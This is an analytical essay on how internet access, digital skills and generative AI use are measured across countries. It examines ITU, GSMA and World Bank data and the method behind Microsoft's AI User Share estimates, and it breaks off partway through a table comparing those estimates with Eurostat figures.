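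The indicator also leaves out how much people do online. Mobile broadband subscriptions average 20 gigabytes of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. The smaller amount is enough for roughly five hours of ordinary video. Text conversations with a chatbot need very little data, so a small allowance limits AI use less than it might seem to.

The ITU's 2024 estimate was that 27% of people in low-income countries had used the internet at all. Misra and colleagues reported this figure as the share who "have reliable internet access", but that share must have been lower.

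### Who is online

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to the ITU's yearly *Facts and Figures*, published in November. About 2 billion do not. In high-income countries, 93% of people are online.

The gap of 61 percentage points in internet use between high-income and low-income countries is much wider than the worldwide gaps between urban and rural people, men and women, or young people and everyone else. Worldwide, 82% of people in towns and cities are online, compared with 63% in the countryside. The share is 79% for men and 74% for women. Among people aged 15 to 24 it is 86%, compared with 74% for everyone else.

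ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use at 77% in Asia-Pacific, 70% in the Arab States and 36% in Africa. Use varies even more between individual countries. World Report Now's *Internet users by country*, which republishes World Bank data for 188 countries, shows a range from 8.6% in Burundi to 100% in Bahrain, with a median of 82.1%.

Country figures appear more slowly than world totals. The approximate ones below, from the ITU's country series, are for 2022 and 2023.

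| Economy | GDP per capita | People using the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1,952 | 35% (2023) |
| India | $2,481 | 56% (2022) |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 92% (2023) |
| Brazil | $10,295 | 84% (2023) |
| Spain | $33,509 | 95% (2023) |
| Japan | $33,767 | 87% (2023) |

Internet use still rises with income at levels where access to electricity has stopped rising. Between India and Spain, the income elasticity is about 0.2 for internet use and 0.002 for access to electricity.

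Jordan has a larger share of its people online than Brazil or Japan, although it is poorer than both. Age probably explains part of the gap with Japan, where nearly three in ten people are 65 or older, while Jordan's population is young. Jordan also had higher AI use than both countries in 2025, so its unusual position is already visible in internet use.

Countries with the same rate of internet use can differ widely in AI use. World Bank data put internet use at 100% in both Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but AI User Share in 2025 was more than three times as high in the Emirates as in Kuwait.

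### The coverage gap and the usage gap

GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators, divides people who do not use mobile internet into two groups. The coverage gap is those who live beyond the reach of a mobile broadband network, and the usage gap is those who live within reach of one but do not use it.

At the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on a device of their own, according to GSMA (2026). Of the 3.4 billion non-users, 3.1 billion were in the usage gap, which leaves about 0.3 billion in the coverage gap. The usage gap is about ten times as large, and new masts in places without a signal could bring at most 0.3 billion people online.

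Mobile internet coverage in Africa grew much faster than use between 2015 and 2024. The share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% to 9%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, a trade-press account of GSMA's data. The usage gap, which is the share of people who have coverage but don't use mobile internet, grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. Coverage therefore rose by 32 points while use rose by only about 12, from roughly 15% to 27%, so most of the people the new networks reached did not start using mobile internet. Little has changed since then. GSMA's Digital Africa Index for 2026 puts coverage at 92% and use on a person's own device at 28%, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

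GSMA's 3.4 billion non-users and the ITU's 2 billion people offline differ largely because GSMA counts only people who go online on their own device as users. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (GSMA, 2025) reports that 58% of the world's people used the internet on their own device at the end of 2024, and another 9% used a shared device. The usage gap was 38% and the coverage gap 4%. These gaps and the 58% add up to 100%, so the people who share a device must be counted in the gaps. Excluding them leaves about 33% of the world offline, much closer to the ITU's 29% for the same year.

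Many of the remaining non-users are children. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* also counts 595 million men, for a total of 1.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. This is far below the 3.4 billion, probably because it covers only adults. The funnel's internet row includes children under 15 and its AI row does not, so a country with many small children will have a low internet figure even if most of its adults are online.

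### Why people with a signal stay offline

GSMA surveys people in low- and middle-income countries about what keeps them off mobile internet. In its 2026 report, the most common barrier is the price of a phone, followed by a lack of digital skills. GSMA's 2025 report also named a lack of awareness, since people who have never heard of mobile internet cannot report its cost as a barrier. Some people see nothing online that is relevant to them. Internet users who would like to go online more mention safety, the cost of data and poor connections.

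The second barrier on the list, a lack of skills, can keep people offline, although the funnel places digital skills after internet use. Someone who cannot read well or does not know how to operate a smartphone may stay offline for that reason, and a cheaper connection alone would do little to change that. Staying offline in turn makes it harder for them to learn digital skills.

Phones are expensive mainly for the poor. By the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. According to TelecomLead, the cost in 2024 was only 16% of monthly GDP per capita in low- and middle-income countries and 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa. National averages therefore understate the burden on poor households by a factor of almost three.

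Data is a smaller but recurring expense. Worldwide, the median price of a basic monthly data plan is 1.2% of gross national income per capita (a measure close to GDP per capita), which meets the United Nations target of 2% or less. In the least developed countries, which the United Nations lists as the poorest and most vulnerable economies, the median is 6.1%. ITU notes that a plan takes a far larger share of income from the poorest 40% of a population than from people on the average income.

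Over the life of a phone, data may well cost more than the phone. If someone in Sub-Saharan Africa with an average income buys a phone for 26% of a month's income and keeps it for two years, the phone costs about 1.1% of their income over that time. But the phone is hard to afford because the buyer must pay the whole price at once. Rural Kenyans faced the same problem with electricity connections, which many may have wanted but could not borrow to pay for.

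Shanahan and Bahia (2025) found in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* that most people who own an internet-capable phone use mobile internet. This fits the view that lacking such a phone is the main obstacle to going online. But the same pattern would appear if people bought these phones only when they already wanted to go online, in which case giving phones to everyone else would have a smaller effect.

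GSMA estimates that a $30 phone would be affordable for up to 1.6 billion more people, and a $20 phone for 2.2 billion. People who could afford a phone might not buy one, however. In the Kenyan experiment, only about a quarter of households bought a connection at less than half price. GSMA also has a commercial interest in cheaper phones, because its members sell the data that new phone owners would use.

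Phones have recently become more expensive, partly because AI data centres compete with them for memory chips. GSMA reports that these chips cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Their price rose by another 80% to 90% in the second quarter of 2026, to at least 3.6 times the level of the third quarter of 2025. Manufacturers are selling far fewer phones under $100, and forecasters expect the largest yearly fall in smartphone shipments on record. The higher prices make it harder for people in poor countries to buy a phone, the device on which most of them would use AI. Growth in mobile internet use had already slowed, from 190 million new users in 2024 to 160 million in 2025.

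### Revised figures and the case of Pakistan

The ITU's figures for internet use are estimates, which it revises every year. It first estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025 and has since raised that to 6.1 billion. It had already raised its figure for 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion. The ITU relies on national surveys, which many poor countries run only every few years, and it estimates internet use for the years in between. When a new survey arrives, it also recalculates its figures for earlier years.

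The changes are larger for groups of countries. The ITU put internet use in low-income countries at 27% in its 2024 edition, 23% in the 2025 edition (reported in Giga's *Global Digital Development*, 2025) and 32% in the 2026 edition. Real growth cannot explain this sequence. The ITU estimated that the number of users grew 7.4% a year in the least developed countries, most of which have low or lower-middle incomes. At that pace, 23% would become about 25% after a year. The rest of the increase must come from new data or from changes in which countries the World Bank classifies as low-income.

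The share of people online in Asia-Pacific rose from 66% in the ITU's 2024 edition to 77% a year later. Those 11 points are about half a billion people, but the ITU estimated that the whole world gained only about 200 million users that year, so much of the increase came from revised estimates rather than new users. India has about a third of the region's people, so its 2022 figure of 56% is probably well below the current level.

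Pakistan matters most for Microsoft's argument. Misra and colleagues estimated that 10% of working-age people there and 33% of the connected population used AI, which implies that about 30% of Pakistanis were online. Pakistan's national household survey for 2024–25 found that more than half were. If half are online, the same 10% estimate means that 20% of the connected population uses AI. That is the average Misra and colleagues found for better-connected economies, so Pakistan would no longer be an example of unusually strong demand among people who are already online.

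The same error can affect any country with an old internet survey. If the internet figure is too low, the country seems to lose more people between electricity and the internet than it does, and fewer between the internet and AI. Researchers who use the funnel to decide what holds a country back should first check the date of its internet survey.

### Submarine cables and jobs in Africa

GSMA estimates that closing the usage gap would add $3.5 trillion to world output between 2023 and 2030, or roughly 0.4% of current world output a year. The estimate assumes that connecting people raises income, which would explain part of the correlation between internet use and GDP per capita.

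*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) studies the new submarine cables that reached the African coast around 2010 and gave countries much faster connections to the rest of the world. Land cables carried the faster service inland. When a submarine cable landed, places close to the land cables benefited, while other places in the same country benefited little or not at all.

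Hjort and Poulsen compared how employment changed near the network and elsewhere. For example, if the share of people with jobs rose by five percentage points near the network and by two points elsewhere, the estimated effect of faster internet would be three points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both kinds of place equally, as a national recession might. It assumes that, without the cables, employment would have changed by the same amount in both.

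Using three sets of surveys from 12 countries, the economists found that employment rates rose by between about 3% and 13%, depending on the data. If 60 of every 100 adults had a job before, about two to eight more would have one afterwards. Most of the gain came in skilled occupations, although people with less schooling also gained. There was little sign that jobs had just moved from unconnected places to connected ones. Data on firms from some of the countries suggested that faster internet helped new firms start and existing ones become more productive and export more. Night-time lights seen from satellites, a rough guide to local income, also grew brighter.

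The economist David Roodman re-examined the study in a 2024 comment and found that most of these results were fragile. Hjort and Poulsen counted a place as connected if it lay within about 500 metres of a land cable. Most of their data could not locate people that precisely, and one of the survey programmes shifts its published locations by up to several kilometres to protect privacy, so many people may be in the wrong group. The results largely disappeared when Roodman located the survey sites differently, widened the connected zone or corrected for a change of satellite at the end of 2009. Random location errors would usually hide a real effect rather than create one, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the results are so sensitive to these choices.

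The study also concerns faster internet for whole towns, including their employers, and many people there were already online before the cables came. It does not show that a household earns more after buying its first smartphone. Hjort and Poulsen found gains, while free electricity connections for households in rural Kenya produced none, perhaps because a town's firms can use faster internet to hire people, but a poor household can do little with electricity until it can afford appliances.

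Even the largest estimate, a 13% rise in employment, is small compared with the income differences the funnel covers. Japan's GDP per capita is 17 times Kenya's. Faster internet may have made some countries slightly richer, but most of the correlation between internet use and income must have other causes, such as the price of a phone relative to what people earn.

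## Digital skills: what the indices measure

Microsoft has used two very different measures for the digital skills stage of the funnel. The 2025 chart by Misra and colleagues uses the World Bank's Digital Adoption Index, while the table for the Global North and the Global South uses ITU survey data. Microsoft was already using the ITU data in its *AI Diffusion Report*, so two versions of the funnel with different third stages appeared in the same year.

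### The Digital Adoption Index

The World Bank built the index with Microsoft for its 2016 *World Development Report*. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the simple average of three sub-indices. *Digital Adoption Index (DAI)*, the World Bank's background note on the method, lists the components as follows.

| Sub-index | Components |
|---|---|
| Businesses | firms with websites, secure servers, download speed, 3G coverage |
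| People | a mobile phone at home, internet access at home |
| Governments | administrative systems (such as payroll, tax and customs), online public services, digital identification |

None of these components measures what a person can do. A household counts as having internet access whether or not anyone in it can tell a news site from an advertisement. Some components have little to do with ordinary people. Under the weights in the note, a country's score rises by 1/45, or about 0.022, when its government goes from no electronic customs system to a complete one. Home internet access, which has a weight of 1/6, would have to rise by about 13% of its full range to have the same effect.

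The World Bank described the index as a benchmark for the "supply side" of the digital economy, not as a measure of skills, and compared it with separate indicators of demand, including the skill level of the labour force. In slides for the report's launch in Africa, the World Bank (2016) put the index on one axis as "technology" and a measure of institutions, skills and regulations on the other as "complements". A country could therefore have plenty of technology but few of the skills to use it, and the funnel's third stage should capture that difference.

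The index also overlaps with much of the internet stage. Home internet access, 3G coverage and download speed make up a third of the score, and adding mobile phones at home brings the total to half. The World Bank estimated missing values, which were common for business websites and download speed, from a country's income per person, its region and a related indicator. For websites, download speed and home internet access, that indicator was the ITU's count of people using the internet, which Misra and colleagues also plotted as the internet stage.

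In the overview of its 2016 report, the World Bank plotted each sub-index against GDP per capita. Some of the index's correlation with income arises because the World Bank used income to estimate some of the scores.

Using the index as a stage of the funnel creates two further problems. First, it is not a share of people, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of a population has digital skills. Subtracting it from the percentage of people online gives a number with no clear meaning, although on a chart the gap looks like people lost between two stages. Second, the index is old. According to the World Bank's official data page, *Digital Adoption Index*, scores exist only for 2014 and 2016, at least six years before ChatGPT.

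Misra and colleagues probably chose the index for its coverage, which extends to 180 countries. The ITU's skills data cover far fewer.

### What the ITU counts as a skill

The ITU collects its skills data for one of the indicators with which the United Nations tracks its Sustainable Development Goals. National statistical offices ask people in household surveys which of 20 activities they have done in the last three months. The activities fall into five areas: information and data literacy, communication and collaboration, digital content creation, problem solving, and safety. Microsoft uses only information and data literacy. In ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the definition of the indicator, that area has four activities:

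- checking whether information found online is true
- finding information about goods or services
- reading or watching news, or reading books, in digital form
- finding health information

Anyone who has done one of the four activities in a three-month period has "basic" skills, and anyone who has done two or more is "above basic". Looking up the price of a phone once in that period is therefore enough for basic information and data literacy. The ITU warns that the indicator is "not a direct assessment of skills", and that nobody knows whether people carried out the activities effectively.

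The measure can also miss skills, because people who are able to do something may have had no reason to do it. This probably matters little for information and data literacy, which has four common activities. It matters more for safety, which has only two, both about protecting accounts, devices or privacy. Someone who set up their accounts carefully a year ago might report neither.

The ITU's guidance allows countries where few people are online to ask everyone the skills questions and to count services that work without the internet, such as mobile banking by text message or automated voice lines for health information. Someone who phones such a line could therefore have basic information skills without ever going online. People with digital skills are a subset of internet users only in countries that restrict the questions to internet users.

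The list of activities has changed several times. According to ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), until 2019 the indicator covered only activities on a computer, such as copying a file, using a spreadsheet formula or writing a program, and excluded those on smartphones. The ITU has since included every device, added activities and grouped them into areas, so older and newer figures are not comparable. Including phones matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

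### How much depends on the skill area

Using information and data literacy to measure digital skills, the third stage, makes adoption look higher than most other skill areas would. ITU's *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025) reports that skills in this area tend to be more common than in any other except communication. At least three-quarters of internet users have basic communication skills in every country that reports on them.

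The ITU also has an overall measure, which requires at least one activity in each of the five areas. Only eight countries have reported it, and their figures range from 16% to 74% of internet users. By this measure, the Global South could have more AI users than people with digital skills. There, 65.7% of people go online, and 15.4% of working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Ignoring the difference in age groups, AI users would be the larger group if fewer than about 23% of the South's internet users had basic skills in all five areas. At least one of the eight countries is below that level.

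ITU (2025) finds that communication skills are nearly universal among internet users at every level of income, while other digital skills are more clearly related to income. It describes the disadvantages as compounding, because low-income countries often have fewer people online and those who are online have fewer skills. Rural internet users match urban ones in communication but lag well behind in content creation and problem solving. Men and women who are online have similar skills in the countries that report on both, so the gender gap is mainly in who gets online.

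Education predicts digital skills better than any other characteristic the ITU examined. In 19 countries with data, internet users with a university-level education did well in most areas, while those with little schooling were far behind in content creation and problem solving. This fits the possibility that schooling raises both income and the use of new technology.

### How few countries report

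All these findings come from a small group of countries. ITU's *Great disparities in Internet users’ skillsets; strongest skills are in communication* (2024) counted 90 countries that had sent any skills data since 2020, of which 40 had sent comparable data on skill levels. A year later the numbers were 88 and 48. Many of the others have asked the questions but have not done the analysis that turns the answers into skill levels.

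The ITU does not estimate figures for countries that report none, and its 2025 definition states that regional and global totals are not available. Microsoft must therefore have calculated the totals for the Global North and the Global South itself. Its 2026 report cites the ITU but doesn't explain how Microsoft combined the countries' figures or handled missing data. If the countries in the South that report data are better organised and more connected than those that don't, the 48.2% figure is too high.

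### The unit of the 70.1% and the 48.2%

Microsoft's digital skills figures, 70.1% for the North and 48.2% for the South, appear to be shares of internet users. The chart's source line reads "Internet users with basic information and data literacy skills", and the ITU's summaries also give skills as shares of internet users. But the chart starts with a population of 100% and narrows at each stage, which suggests that the figures are shares of all people. If they are shares of internet users, multiplying them by the rate of internet use gives the shares of the population with digital skills, which are much lower.

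| Reading of Microsoft's figures | North, share of all people | South, share of all people | People worldwide without digital skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of all people | 70.1% | 48.2% | about 3.8 billion |
| Shares of internet users | 63.2% | 31.7% | about 5 billion |

The last column assumes a world population of 8.1 billion, with about a fifth in the North, as Microsoft's AI figures for the North, the South and the world imply. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* used the same ITU measure and put the number of people without the basics for using AI at "nearly four billion". That matches the first row, so the percentages are almost certainly meant as shares of all people.

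On this reading, about 78% of internet users in the North and 73% in the South have basic information skills. This difference is small, so most of the gap in the skills row reflects the gap in internet use. If the South's internet users were as skilled as the North's, its skills figure would rise from 48.2% to only 51.1%. If the same share of people were online in the South as in the North, with its users' skills unchanged, the figure would rise to 66.1%.

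The totals may still mix shares of all people with shares of internet users. The ITU defines the indicator as a share of the "in-scope population", which can mean different things in different surveys. Canada, for example, reports shares of internet users. Treating such figures as shares of all people would overstate how many people have skills, most of all where few people are online.

### Tested and self-reported skills

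The main international test of adults is the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Interviewers visit a sample of people aged 16 to 65 and give them tasks. In the first round, which began in 2011, one part of the test measured digital skills directly, with tasks such as sorting emails and finding information on websites. The OECD replaced that part in the 2023 round with a more general test of problem solving, so the newest results cover literacy, numeracy and problem solving in 31 countries and economies, but do not measure digital skills directly.

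Japan's result in the first round depended heavily on which adults were counted. Among adults who took the digital test, the Japanese had the highest average score. But more than a third of Japanese adults did not take it, because they had no experience with computers, failed a short test of basic computer use or preferred to take the assessment on paper. As a result, the share of all Japanese adults who reached the upper levels was only about average.

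The European Union's digital skills indicator is the share of all people aged 16 to 74 who say they have recently done at least one activity in each of five areas. The ITU's overall measure has the same five-area requirement. In 2023 the EU figure was 56%, and national figures ranged from 28% in Romania to 83% in the Netherlands.

The Netherlands and Finland are near the top on both the EU's self-reported indicator and the OECD's tests, but the two measures can rank other countries in opposite orders. Spain is well ahead of Germany on the EU indicator but behind it on the tests. The table adds Germany to the six example economies to show this.

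| Economy | Basic digital skills, self-reported (EU, 2023) | Tested literacy (OECD, 2023) | AI User Share, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | missing | missing | 7.8% |
| India | missing | missing | 14.2% |
| Jordan | missing | missing | 25.4% |
| Brazil | missing | missing | 15.6% |
| Spain | 66% | below average | 39.7% |
| Germany | 52% | above average | 26.5% |
| Japan | missing | among the highest | 16.7% |

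Neither survey covers Kenya, India, Jordan or Brazil, and the EU's also excludes Japan. The ITU's published summaries and Microsoft's reports give no digital skills figures for individual countries. Misra and colleagues list income and AI use for all six economies but no skills scores. Digital skills, unlike electricity and the internet, therefore have no comparable figure across the six.

Spain, Germany and Japan rank in the opposite order on AI use and tested literacy. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a test measures what people can do, while the EU indicator, the ITU indicator and AI User Share measure what people have recently done. People who do many things online are likely to try a chatbot as well, so self-reported skills may correlate with AI use even if ability has little to do with it.

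### What skill a chatbot needs

Starting to use a chatbot takes little skill, because a person only has to open a website or app, put a request into words, and read or listen to the answer. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes part of South Korea's surge in AI use to an April 2025 craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. The report says the feature required "no technical skills" and attracted millions of first-time users, many of whom went on to try other uses. This seems to conflict with Misra and colleagues' premise that AI is difficult to use without basic digital skills, though South Koreans already had strong digital skills.

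Reading and writing matter more than most of the activities on the ITU's list. Neither the World Bank index nor the ITU indicator measures literacy directly. The OECD's survey does, but it leaves out nearly all poor countries. Voice chatbots reduce the need for typing and even reading, provided they work well in the user's language. Chatbots can also now do several of the ITU's content creation activities for their users, such as using spreadsheets and writing code, so people without those skills may have the most to gain from AI.

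Judging a chatbot's answer is harder than getting one, because a chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Among these measures, the item closest to this skill is the ITU's question about checking whether online information is true. But the ITU counts people as having basic information skills if they have done any one of four activities, including checking, so they can qualify without ever having done so. Even the ITU's broader index of digital development for 2026 does not fully capture digital skills, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*.

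The ITU's definition also blurs the line between digital skills and AI use. Someone whose only online activity in three months was asking a chatbot about a rash would presumably have found health information, and so would count as having basic digital skills. That person would enter the digital skills and generative AI stages of the funnel at the same time, so it would be unclear whether the skill came before the use.

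## Generative AI use: how a country's share of users is estimated

Few governments count their AI users, so the figures for this last stage of adoption are estimates. Microsoft's AI User Share, which scales up data from Windows computers, shows much higher use in rich countries than in poor ones, as do most other measures. But the scaling creates part of the gap in Microsoft's figures, and most of the poorest countries have no estimate of their own.

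Microsoft released its figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Japan's share rose to 24.7% that quarter. The table uses the first quarter so all six example economies have a figure for the same period.

| Economy | GDP per capita | AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | Rank among 147 economies |
|---|---|---|---|
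| Kenya | $1,952 | 8.7% | 119 |
| India | $2,481 | 17.6% | 63 |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 29.7% | 27 |
| Brazil | $10,295 | 19.1% | 58 |
| Spain | $33,509 | 44.2% | 6 |
| Japan | $33,767 | 22.5% | 48 |

All six shares have risen since the first half of 2025, but their order is the same.

### Counting AI users on Windows computers

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data, called telemetry, unless their owners opt out. Microsoft draws on data from more than a billion devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Misra and colleagues use this data to identify visits to the 19 AI services on their list. Anyone who makes a single visit in the period counts as a user, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out.

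The researchers leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer activity of any kind in a month, or about three minutes a day. Many light users do most of their computing on another device, where Microsoft cannot see their AI use, so including them would lower the estimate. But the filter also removes people who rarely use a computer at all. If 80 of every 100 Windows users pass it and 24 of those 80 use AI, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate is 24% if none of the other 20 use AI.

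In parts of Europe the vast majority of users opt out of sharing data. Where the opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's own AI rate with the world's. The country's rate gets a weight equal to its opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate, and the world's rate gets the rest. Suppose 40% of the recorded Windows users in a country use AI, compared with 20% worldwide, and people there share data at half the average rate. Each figure then gets half the weight, and the blended rate is 30%. Blending would also raise a low rate, so it makes countries with little data look more alike than they are.

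### From computers to the whole population

Misra and colleagues next estimate how common computers are. They divide the number of Windows devices active in a month by the share of computers and tablets that run Windows, which they take from StatCounter, a web analytics firm. This gives an estimate that includes Macs and other devices. They then divide by the working-age population to get the number of devices per person.

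That number can exceed 1, because some people have one computer at work and another at home, so the researchers rescale it. If r is an economy's number of devices per person, m is the lowest number in any economy and h is the 90th percentile (the level that only a tenth of economies exceed), then

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (r − m) / (h − m)

The factor is 0.1 for the economy with the fewest devices and 1 for an economy at the 90th percentile. Economies above that percentile presumably also get 1, since the researchers describe it as a cap. The table shows what the factor would be if the lowest economy had 1 device per 100 people and the 90th percentile were 100.

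| Devices per 100 working-age people | Device factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 34 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the AI rate among Windows users by the device factor gives the estimated share of working-age people who use AI on a computer. Microsoft has no equivalent data from phones, so the researchers multiply the computer share by StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. This assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other internet use.

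Some people use AI on both a computer and a phone, so adding the two shares would count them twice. The researchers therefore subtract the product of the shares. This is correct if people who use AI on a computer are as likely as others to use it on a phone.

Suppose 30% of Windows users in a country use AI, the device factor is 0.4 and the mobile ratio is 1.5:

- on a computer: 30% × 0.4 = 12%
- on a phone: 12% × 1.5 = 18%
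- on both: 12% × 18% = 2.2%
- AI User Share: 12% + 18% − 2.2% = 27.8%

People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and say it could lead to a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If everyone in the example who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 18%, not 27.8%.

The phone step adds a lot to the estimate even in the economies with the highest use. If the device factor is 1 and phones and computers generate equal traffic, AI use by 36% of Windows users produces an estimated share of 59%, the figure for the United Arab Emirates in 2025.

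When a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, the researchers replace that ratio with the average, so a slightly higher ratio can lower the estimated share of users by about a third. For example, suppose 4% of people in a country use AI on a computer and the region's average ratio is 2. The researchers would keep a mobile ratio of 3.6, which gives a total of 17.8%, but replace a ratio of 3.7 with 2, which gives 11.7%.

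### The floor under the poorest countries

Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 in the device factor because, without it, the method would give almost no AI users in an economy with very few computers. They considered such results unrealistically low.

Suppose the economy with the fewest devices has one for every 100 working-age people, 20% of its Windows users use AI, and its mobile ratio is 3. The floor sets its device factor at 0.1, so 2% of people are estimated to use AI on a computer and 6% on a phone, for a total of 7.9%. With the actual figure of 0.01, the shares would be 0.2% and 0.6%, and the total would be 0.8%. The floor therefore accounts for nine-tenths of the estimate.

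The researchers had a good reason to add a correction, because data from computers will miss most AI users in a country where few people own a computer and many own a phone. If 2% of people have a computer and 40% have a smartphone, the mobile ratio would have to be about 20 to reflect that. Traffic ratios are much lower, because people with computers load far more pages each, and the rule about regional averages would remove a ratio that stood out. But the paper doesn't show that 0.1 is the right size for the correction. A floor of 0.05 would have given the same economy 4%.

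The lowest share in Microsoft's table for the first quarter of 2026 is 5.7%, in Cambodia. A method with this floor would produce a minimum of about 5.7% even if some countries had hardly any AI users.

### Income on both sides of the correlation

Scaling by device ownership, which rises with income, can produce a gap between countries on its own. For example, 25% of Windows users might use AI in both a rich and a poor country. If the rich country has a device factor of 1 and a mobile ratio of 0.8, its estimated share of AI users is 25% on computers, 20% on phones and 40% in total. If the poor country has a device factor of 0.2 and a mobile ratio of 2, its estimates are 5%, 10% and 14.5%. The rich country's AI User Share is then 2.8 times the poor one's.

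Accounting for access to devices can be reasonable, because people without a computer or a phone cannot use a chatbot, and a measure that ignored them would exaggerate AI use in poor countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in these estimates comes from counting computers and assuming that AI use follows, not from observing AI use. Counting devices also exaggerates the difference in access, since an office worker in Germany may have two computers while a family in Kenya shares one.

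The other adjustments work in the opposite direction. Because of the floor, an economy with ten times as many computers as the poorest one has a device factor less than twice as high, which narrows the differences among poor countries. The net effect on the correlation of 0.83 is therefore uncertain. Comparing income with the AI rate among Windows users, before any scaling, would show how much of the correlation comes from the method, but Microsoft's tables include only the final estimates.

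The device factor is unlikely to account for much of the gap between Spain and Japan, because the two countries are equally rich and computers are common in both. Blending with the world average would only have narrowed the gap.

The estimates may also depend on internet use, one of the earlier stages. Microsoft's 2026 report lists internet penetration among the adjustments, although the formula in the 2025 paper does not include it. If Microsoft does scale its estimates by internet use, a country with a smaller share of people online automatically gets a lower estimated share of AI users, and the drop from one stage to the next is partly an assumption.

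### Countries with a borrowed figure

Misra and colleagues make separate estimates only for economies with at least 2 million inhabitants and enough traffic. For the 36 of the 147 economies that fall short, they pool the data with their neighbours' data and give every economy in the group the group's average.

Of the 36 economies, 29 are in Sub-Saharan Africa, where only 12 economies, including Kenya, have their own estimate. Among the 18 economies with a known GDP per capita below $1,000, only Gambia and Lesotho have their own. Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ethiopia, the three countries with the most people without electricity, all have regional averages.

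Very different countries therefore have identical figures. In the first quarter of 2026, Nigeria, Niger, Mauritania and nine other West African countries were all at 10.1%, although Mauritania's GDP per capita is more than three times Niger's. Eight East African countries were at 7.6%, including South Sudan, where only 5% of people have electricity. Even allowing for the difference in age groups, that would mean nearly everyone with electricity there uses AI.

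These averages hide any income gradient within a region, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether Burundi uses less AI than Tanzania. They are reasonable placeholders on a world map, but the funnel is meant to explain low AI use in these same countries, where AI use has not been measured.

### Website visits and ChatGPT accounts

The World Bank's web-traffic estimate comes from *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), in which Yan Liu and He Wang used data on visits to AI websites from the analytics firm Semrush. Misra and colleagues compared their own ranking with the World Bank's ranking of economies by ChatGPT traffic per internet user and found that the two broadly agreed on Singapore, the United States and Canada. But Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis topped the World Bank's list, which Misra and colleagues attributed to a few heavy users in very small populations.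 Their own method cannot be used to check this explanation, because it leaves out Brunei and St Kitts and Nevis as too small and gives Suriname the same regional average as Venezuela.

The two methods' estimates differ most for the poorest countries. In a 2025 update, Liu, Jingyun Huang and Wang estimated that about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries. About three in ten people in low-income countries are online, so 0.7% of internet users is roughly 0.2% of the population, or at most about 0.4% of working-age people. Microsoft's figures for low-income countries in the first half of 2025 were between 5% and 11%, more than ten times as high.

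Counting tools other than ChatGPT could close only a little of this gap. The rest comes from errors in opposite directions. Web traffic data leave out phone apps, through which many people in poor countries go online, so the World Bank's figures are probably too low. Microsoft's floor and regional averages probably make its figures too high. The true share may lie anywhere between the two. Where it lies matters for the funnel, because Misra and colleagues found that people who are online in the least connected countries use AI at least as much as people online elsewhere, whereas the World Bank's figures imply that they use it far less.

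OpenAI has the most direct data on ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, with especially fast growth in countries with a GDP per capita between $10,000 and $40,000. This figure can be used to check Microsoft's world total. Microsoft's estimate of 15.1% of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people is about 800 million users. Around 150 million of those were in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. That leaves about 650 million people in the rest of the world who used any of 19 tools over half a year, which is fewer than used ChatGPT alone in a single week.

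Some of the difference arises because OpenAI counts accounts and includes teenagers under 15 and people over 64. Still, Microsoft's estimates look too low for the world as a whole, though they are probably too high for the poorest countries. If both are true, the real gap between rich and poor countries is wider than the published one.

Misra and colleagues warn that they receive limited data from parts of China, and their list of tools leaves out Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots, made by TikTok's parent company ByteDance. They estimated that China had more than 195 million AI users in 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's official internet survey, counted 515 million in June of that year. China has so many people that this discrepancy could noticeably change the average for the Global South, if Microsoft includes China in that group.

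### Official surveys in Europe and the United States

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, collects data from national surveys that ask people aged 16 to 74 whether they have used generative AI in the last three months. In 2025, 32.7% said they had. The surveys use random samples of the whole population, including people who are offline, so they are the best available test of Microsoft's estimates for Europe.

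| Country | Eurostat, 2025 | AI User Share, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 48% | 28.7% |
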